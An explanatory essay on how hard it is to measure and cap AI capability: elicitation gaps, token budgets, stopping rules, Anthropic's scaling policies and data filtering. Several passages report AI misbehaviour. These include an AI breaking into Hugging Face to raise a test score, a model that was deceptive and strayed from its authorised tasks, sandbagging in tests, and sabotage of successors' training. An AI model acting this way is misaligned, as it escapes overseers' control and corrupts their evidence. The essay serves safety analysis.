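The time horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons inferred from the public capabilities index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Both gaps are more than five doublings, wider than the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The companies' figures cover messier work, so the gaps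 don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. A plan for "a 40-hour model" therefore has to specify the kind of work before any test can confirm that the model reached the target.

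## Capability found after testing and release

A different choice of tasks could have raised or lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but weak elicitation nearly always makes an estimate too low. A model given a poor prompt, too few tools or too little computing time will fail at tasks it could have done, while even the best elicitation can't bring out an ability the model lacks.

Ordinary measurement error shrinks as testers add tasks and repeat attempts, but the elicitation gap can grow after testing ends if someone writes a better scaffold or computing becomes cheap enough to let the model work longer. A model that tested inside a capability window in March could be above it by September without further training.

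### What an enhancement is worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training run and sorted them into five types:

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Lets the model use other software | A calculator or web browser |
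| Prompting | Changes the text the model receives | Adding solved examples |
| Scaffolding | Organises the work of one or more copies of the model | An agent that splits a job into subtasks |
| Solution choice | Picks one of several attempts | Submitting the most common answer |
| Data | Fine-tunes the model on better examples | Maths papers with their formulas intact |

Some of these include a little fine-tuning, which does change the weights, but at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

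A 5-point gain on one benchmark may take much more capability than a 5-point gain on another, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
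4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, researchers fine-tuned a language model to rate whether a proposed solution to a maths word problem was correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers used the one that the rating model scored highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the rating model took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

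Sometimes the available models allow a point estimate instead of a lower bound. A better way of training such a judge raised a maths score by about 8 points. On the same test, 200 times more pretraining compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Each GPT generation used to take 100 times as much compute as the one before, so at that rate a gain of 10 is worth half a generation, though only on the tasks the enhancement helps with. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on maths and factual questions but almost no gain on translation.

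Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They took their figures from published papers, whose writers had an incentive to choose flattering benchmarks. A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that benchmark. One maths estimate was 1.2 million, which probably reflects the extrapolation more than the enhancement. The method also fails for tasks, such as operating laboratory equipment, that a model can't attempt at all without a scaffold.

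### How much OpenAI left for others to find

METR ran its own experiment on GPT-4 in a 2024 case study. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, which ranged from repairing a misconfigured server to answering science questions with a web browser. METR tested the pretrained model and OpenAI's later releases with the same basic scaffold, then tried to improve the results itself:

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
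|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. That scaffold gave the model more tools and had it generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. These changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

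METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so part of the 26 points may reflect poor prompting. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, which OpenAI had less reason to train. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

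### Where later gains come from

Models can improve in use in ways other than fine-tuning and scaffolds. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three sources of added capability that don't depend on a better base model.

Inference gain comes from using more computing time per task. In one example, a technique of this kind let an open model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model.

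Systems gain comes from what people build around a model. Google DeepMind gave one of its own language models tools including a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, became the first such agent to find a security flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Outsiders can also build systems around a developer's model. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a spying campaign. Once somebody knows how to build a good scaffold, the design can spread freely.

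Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data on dangerous pathogens. A government might connect a model to its collection of undisclosed software flaws and make it much better at hacking than any public test had shown. Goemans and colleagues consider the size of the gain very hard to estimate, and they give no measured case because holders of such assets keep them secret.

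### The same model with a larger budget

The clearest recent evidence of a large gap comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its earlier tests of hacking skill, AISI stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports how the 80% time horizon changed when models could use 50 million tokens. It rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models at the time. The two estimates for each model differed only in the token budget, since AISI counted an attempt as successful only if the model solved the task within that budget.

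An increase from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated with the smaller budget that hacking horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that rate. The 14-hour figure is rough. Two months earlier, AISI had said it kept the budget small partly because, without that limit, models succeeded so often that their horizons became impossible to calculate. Testers may therefore have to choose between a precise figure that is too low and a more realistic one that they can barely measure.

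A fixed token budget limits performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. On this attack and a simulated industrial one, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get the improvement.

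Raising a model's token budget can reveal more capability at little expense. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

Outside hacking, the gains vary enormously. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models larger budgets on five other benchmarks, all with one simple scaffold:

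| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

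The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use generous budgets there, and the table shows only the gains from budgets above the usual range. AISI found that scores on those benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

Even the large gains may overstate what an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Hackers, however, often get such feedback automatically, because an attack visibly works or fails. The FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems, and the gains varied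 between models by about as much as the average gain.

Changing the scaffold can also change a model's score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified differed between scaffolds by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. When Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold for this test in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

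The same month, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no such effect. It compared METR's plain scaffolds with the companies' own programming agents. Across METR's usual random selections of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex only 14.5% of the time. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

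METR's and AISI's results are compatible. METR started with more than three times AISI's starting budget and increased it fourfold, while AISI increased its own twentyfold. They also used different tasks, and AISI cautions that its hacking findings may not apply to all software work.

Claude Mythos Preview improved after its early checkpoint because the model itself had changed, so testing the final weights would have caught the improvement. The gains that AISI found were different, because retesting the same weights with the same small budget would not have revealed them.

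### Whether the gap is shrinking

Training now does some of what scaffolds used to do. Large-scale reinforcement learning rewards a model for planning, using tools and recovering from its own mistakes over many steps, so a developer brings out much of the capability that is easy to elicit before anyone else sees the model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) sums this up as "post-training ate the harness" (a harness is a scaffold). Its evidence is only suggestive and comes from early and final versions of one model family, DeepSeek V4.

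*Harness Engineering* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis, that a few basic tools raise success steeply and that further work on a scaffold adds little to the number of tasks completed. The paper did not measure this curve, but two results are consistent with it. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did not outperform its plain scaffolds, and the paper cites a result in which a deliberately minimal scaffold was enough to reach about 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

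Developers concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, so models get much less practice at running a small business, managing a long project or judging conflicting evidence. When a model makes a silly mistake in such work, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or only needs better training and tools to use an ability it already has.

A cautious developer could set a provisional upper bound on a model's capability by assuming that, with good elicitation, it would do messy work as well as it does the tasks it trained on. This probably overestimates most skills, which makes it useful for safety. But it is hard to say what level of messy work corresponds to a given level of programming, and the assumption doesn't cover skills that nobody thought to compare.

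Practical use might also show gains that benchmarks miss. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in what people could do with AI came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models, and that METR's chart leaves this out. METR had tested both products, but it conceded that people mostly use them interactively and often check on the work, while its test agents work alone. A scaffold could therefore help a person a great deal without lengthening the horizon METR measures.

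The strongest reason to doubt that the whole gap is shrinking is that, in AISI's tests, newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did. Among models from the previous year, the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the low budget, they would double every two and a half months at the high one. A developer that always tested at the low budget would underestimate each new model's capability by more than the last one's.

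Some of this gap would remain even if the score from a single attempt had stopped improving. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that on RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks, a scaffold can run several separate attempts and keep the one with the highest score. This works only where the system has access to a reliable score.

Goemans and colleagues expect basic scaffolds, such as simple tools and prompts, to add less as models improve. They think elaborate scaffolds with many steps and extensive tools may add more, because only a capable model can use them. They accept the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, but answer that more people can now reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only the best models reach the highest level.

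On this evidence, the gap from better scaffolds has probably narrowed on standard programming tasks, while the gap from more computing time has probably widened in hacking. Nobody has measured the gap well for messy work. Hacking ability helps set the upper limit of the capability window, so a developer who underestimates it can miss that a model is too capable. Alignment research sets the lower limit and includes much of the messy work, so a developer might also reject a model that was already good enough.

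### A margin for later gains

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers keep a safety buffer by taking precautions at a lower measured capability level than the one they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger the precautions long before it could do the dangerous work reliably.

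For a plan with a narrow window, every point of margin also makes the target smaller. Suppose the window is 8 points wide on an index and aiming errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer subtracts a margin from the top and aims for the middle of the rest:

| Margin | Width of the remaining target | Chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 95% |
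| 3 points | 5 points | 79% |
| 6 points | 2 points | 38% |

A margin of 8 points leaves no possible target. A developer can reduce the margin it needs by eliciting the model's capabilities more fully before deciding, since the margin has to cover only the gains not found in testing. It could also keep the model in-house and limit its tools and computing time, but this works only if nobody steals the weights.

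The right size for the margin is much harder to work out. Computing time is the easiest part to account for, because success on AISI's hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Multiplying the budget by ten again would add 3.3 doublings and bring the success rate to about 48%, if the trend continued. But it may not continue. In the simulated company attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving within the budgets tested, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

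Scaffolds and fine-tuning have no comparable trend. An enhancement worth 5 times the training compute and another worth 20 times could together be worth 100 times if they help in separate ways, or little more than 20 times if they fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues suspected that such gains overlap but had too little data to say by how much. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to estimate how the gains accumulate over time and concluded that existing data were insufficient. Larger models also often benefit more from an enhancement, so a margin based on the last model may be too small for the next.

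Whether testers could have found a gain in advance depends on the kind of gain. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do from training that extends what it can do. Giving the model many tries at each task can reveal the reliability gains but may miss what later training adds, as with the BoxNet puzzles. It also would not help with a model that deliberately underperformed in tests, since the model could fail every time.

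No margin can cover everything that anyone might do with a model. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest the narrower standard of what someone with given resources could get the model to do within a given time. A developer could then set one margin for a lone criminal with a few thousand dollars and another for a government with its own experts and secret data. The developer would still have to guess how good scaffolds will be by the end of that period.

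If a margin turns out too small, monitoring after release can partly make up for it. Goemans and colleagues propose watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques and retesting released models when one appears. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond by limiting access or blocking certain uses. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't do this, so the margin for such a model has to be large enough from the start.

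## Correcting the aim during and after training

A developer can hit a capability window without predicting the model's capability level, by training in small steps, testing a checkpoint after each one, and stopping when the model reaches the window. This is the strongest reply to the evidence on poor forecasts, because the developer only has to recognise the right level when the model gets there. How well it works depends on the size of the steps, the speed and accuracy of the tests, and whether the developer actually stops.

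### Train, test and stop

The developer picks a trigger level in advance and stops at the first checkpoint that tests at or above it. The furthest the model can end up above the trigger is roughly

largest excess = s + r × d + e

Here s is the gain in capability between two checkpoints, r is the gain per day if training continues during a test, d is the length of the test in days, and e is the largest amount by which the test is likely to understate the model's level. In the worst case, the model was e points above the trigger when a test put it just below. It then gained s points before the next checkpoint, and another r × d points while the testers worked on that one.

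In a hypothetical example, a safety plan requires a model between 150 and 154 on a capabilities index. A fast reinforcement learning run adds 0.4 points a day, the developer saves a checkpoint every five days, and a full test takes two weeks. The developer sends the testers a checkpoint with a true level of 152 and lets the run continue. Five days later, the model in training reaches 154. By day 14, when the testers report that the checkpoint was within the range, the model in training is at 157.6.

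The developer can still delete the newer weights and go back to the checkpoint, so the overshoot is partly reversible. But for nine days the developer had a model that was unsafe by the standards of its own plan. Someone could have stolen it, or it could have done damage itself, since models in this kind of training often run code and use tools.

Pausing the run during each test removes that danger. If the tests can understate the model's level by up to 2.5 points, the options compare like this:

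| Procedure | Step | Gain during test | Test error | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train through each two-week test | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 10.1 points |
| Pause during each test | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 points |
| Pause, with steps a quarter as long | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 points |

With the trigger at the bottom of a 4-point window, only the last procedure reliably keeps the model inside the window, and it is very slow. A run that gains 20 points takes 50 days without pauses, 190 days with a two-week pause after every 2 points, and 610 days with a two-week pause after every half point. In practice, a developer would use quick tests for most of the run and save the full test for checkpoints near the window, but the quick tests must then be accurate enough to show when the window is near.

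Smaller steps don't reduce test error. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was equivalent to about 18 index points, far more than any step in the table. Testing many checkpoints in a row averages out some of the random error, but if testers use the same weak scaffold every time, every result will be too low.

The loop suits pretraining better than post-training. A pretraining run at constant speed uses half its compute in its second half, so the last doubling of compute in a 90-day run takes 45 days. But a pretraining checkpoint hasn't been post-trained yet, so testing it can miss much of what the finished model will do.

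Testing a very capable checkpoint is also risky. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described how an autonomous AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, to get a better score on a hacking test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced his company to pause its own training.

### Anthropic's interval and buffer

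The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a stopping rule of this kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to the catastrophic harm they could enable, and committed the company to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged that it might overshoot a threshold by accident, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time.

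Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute includes improvements in method, so a new method that halved the compute needed for a given result counted as a doubling. The company also committed to testing every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the capability level it was worried about.

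Suppose that level corresponds to 600 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model has 99 units at one test and 396 at the next. It can then grow by another factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600, and the testers have to finish before then.

How long they have depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, and 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. At those rates, the growth during a test would be:

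| Length of test | Ninefold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.09 times | 1.18 times |
| One month | 1.20 times | 1.44 times |
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

A one-month test fits within the factor of 1.5 at either pace, but only barely at the faster one. A six-week test no longer fits once the pace of progress has doubled. Both paces are averages over a year, and capability can rise much faster during a single training run.

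The buffer also had to cover abilities the testers failed to bring out. The enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied typically improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would, so one good technique discovered after the test could use up a sixfold buffer. Anthropic tried to limit this risk by using elicitation methods close to the best it knew during testing.

The policy also covered overshoot. If a model had passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. Before each run, staff would also write internal forecasts of the model's capabilities, including the chance that it would reach the next level. Comparing a set of those forecasts with the results would measure aiming error directly.

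By May 2025 the rule had become looser in some ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold interval, counted from the last fully tested model, but extended the three-month limit to six months. Testing and the decision that followed were supposed to take about a month. Anthropic would replace the sixfold buffer with an argument that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in post-training. If it couldn't make that argument, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

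If the only aim is to avoid overshoot, it is sensible to assume a model has crossed the limit whenever the tests leave doubt. But if the plan requires a model within a capability window, this rule will lead the developer to reject more models that were inside the window as the tests get noisier.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Its recommendations for the whole industry call for a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of the fixed safety levels in the old policy. Anthropic said it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The change is an honest response to the difficulty of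 measuring capabilities, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the argument.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary.

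Amodei's delay is meant to raise the capability level that Anthropic can handle safely, which moves the upper edge of the window without changing the aim. It probably won't slow capabilities much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the six-week delay, so the run can start in January with better methods. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to move its chips to post-training anyway.

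The second measure is closer to a checkpoint rule. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require such a wait across the industry, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland expects more from the waits than from the pretraining delay:

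| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Even that total assumes no progress during the waits, when the company can keep working with its older models.

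To help with aiming, the tests must finish before the new model starts improving its successor. A review as long as METR's of Claude Mythos 5.1, which took ten business days, would just fit in the two-week wait, but the month that Anthropic allowed for full testing in 2025 would not. As Amodei worded it, the commitment also lets Anthropic use a new model for alignment research during the wait. Two weeks is a very short time for that research, but the safety plans call for doing it before the model works on its successor.

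### Changing the profile instead of the level

A developer that can't stop a model at the right overall capability level might still be able to limit the particular skills that make it dangerous. The best-supported method is to filter the material needed for those skills out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered model what it had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, reports that the filtered models remained resistant to this fine-tuning.

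This is much better than what ordinary safety training achieves. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly suppresses an ability that the model keeps, and more fine-tuning can bring it back. Anthropic assumed in 2023 that an attacker could almost certainly remove such safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. So a developer who uses post-training to lower a model's score on a hacking test may not have changed what a determined user could get the model to do.

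Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, might remove an ability from a model that already has it. The developer would train a fresh model on selected outputs of the old one, leaving out the unwanted skill. The evidence for this is limited. *Deep Ignorance* describes an earlier experiment that combined distillation with filtered data, but it covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. *Deep Ignorance* itself tested a model about 14 times as large, with attacks of up to 20 times as many steps.

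Filtering is expensive on very large datasets, makes mistakes, and can lower the quality of the remaining text, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, which makes it harder to use for keeping a model within a capability window. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is found in a fairly distinct body of text, but hacking draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful for research. A model can also get better at hacking through trial and error in reinforcement learning, without reading anything about it.

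*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a related problem with information that has both good and bad uses. The researchers suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and keep a fully capable one for trusted users. They also hypothesize that filtering out text about how people test and monitor AI might make models worse at scheming. But an alignment researcher needs that same information, so filtering it out would lower both the danger and the usefulness, and the window might end up no wider.

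Filtering also can't stop a model from looking things up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through tools such as online search. A developer could cut off internet access, but a research model needs it to read new papers.

Nobody has shown that any of these methods can keep one skill weak in a leading model without affecting its other skills. The strongest result comes from a 6.9-billion-parameter model and covers only one area of knowledge. Training aimed at one behaviour often affects others. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, fixing any of the ten alignment failures made the small models worse at following instructions.

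### A withheld model still exists

If a finished model turns out too capable or too badly behaved, the developer can decline to release it. This protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to prevent theft of the model or harm that the model causes inside the company. Those dangers set the upper edge of the capability window in most of the plans. Anthropic's 2023 policy made the same distinction between deployment risks, which come from using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely having one.

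A clear test failure can stop a company from launching a model it has already paid to train, at least for a while, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had cancelled plans to launch the model in October because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, rather than a missed capability target.

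The stronger unreleased models pose a more serious problem for capability windows. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they sold, that these models had been difficult to control in internal tests, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe.

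Internal use may even carry the highest risk. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned model to mostly concern systems that AI companies themselves rely on heavily, because such a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models. It lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale as one limit of its analysis.

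Anthropic has also stopped general releases for now. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The pause doesn't stop Anthropic from training a stronger model. Amodei's proposals for legislation would go further by letting the government block internal training and use as well as commercial launches.

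### When rivals keep going

A stopping rule works only if the developer obeys it, and competition makes that hard. In the worked example, pausing for every test added 140 days to a 50-day run. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead that small could lose all of it by testing carefully during one run.

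Anthropic said it dropped its unilateral commitments because, if one company stopped while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, though many readers had taken it as a firm promise to pause.

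A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued against stopping alone with a numerical example. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping alone makes the outcome worse by its own estimate. The argument depends on the 20-point gap, and every company has a motive to believe that it would be the safer one. Häggström rejects this reasoning and holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

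In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that doing so probably requires an international agreement.

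Without such an agreement, a company can promise to stop if its rivals do. Anthropic's current policy includes commitments of this kind, which apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. To be confident, it would have to know how capable its rivals' best models are, including unreleased ones, and that is harder to measure from outside than the capability of its own models.
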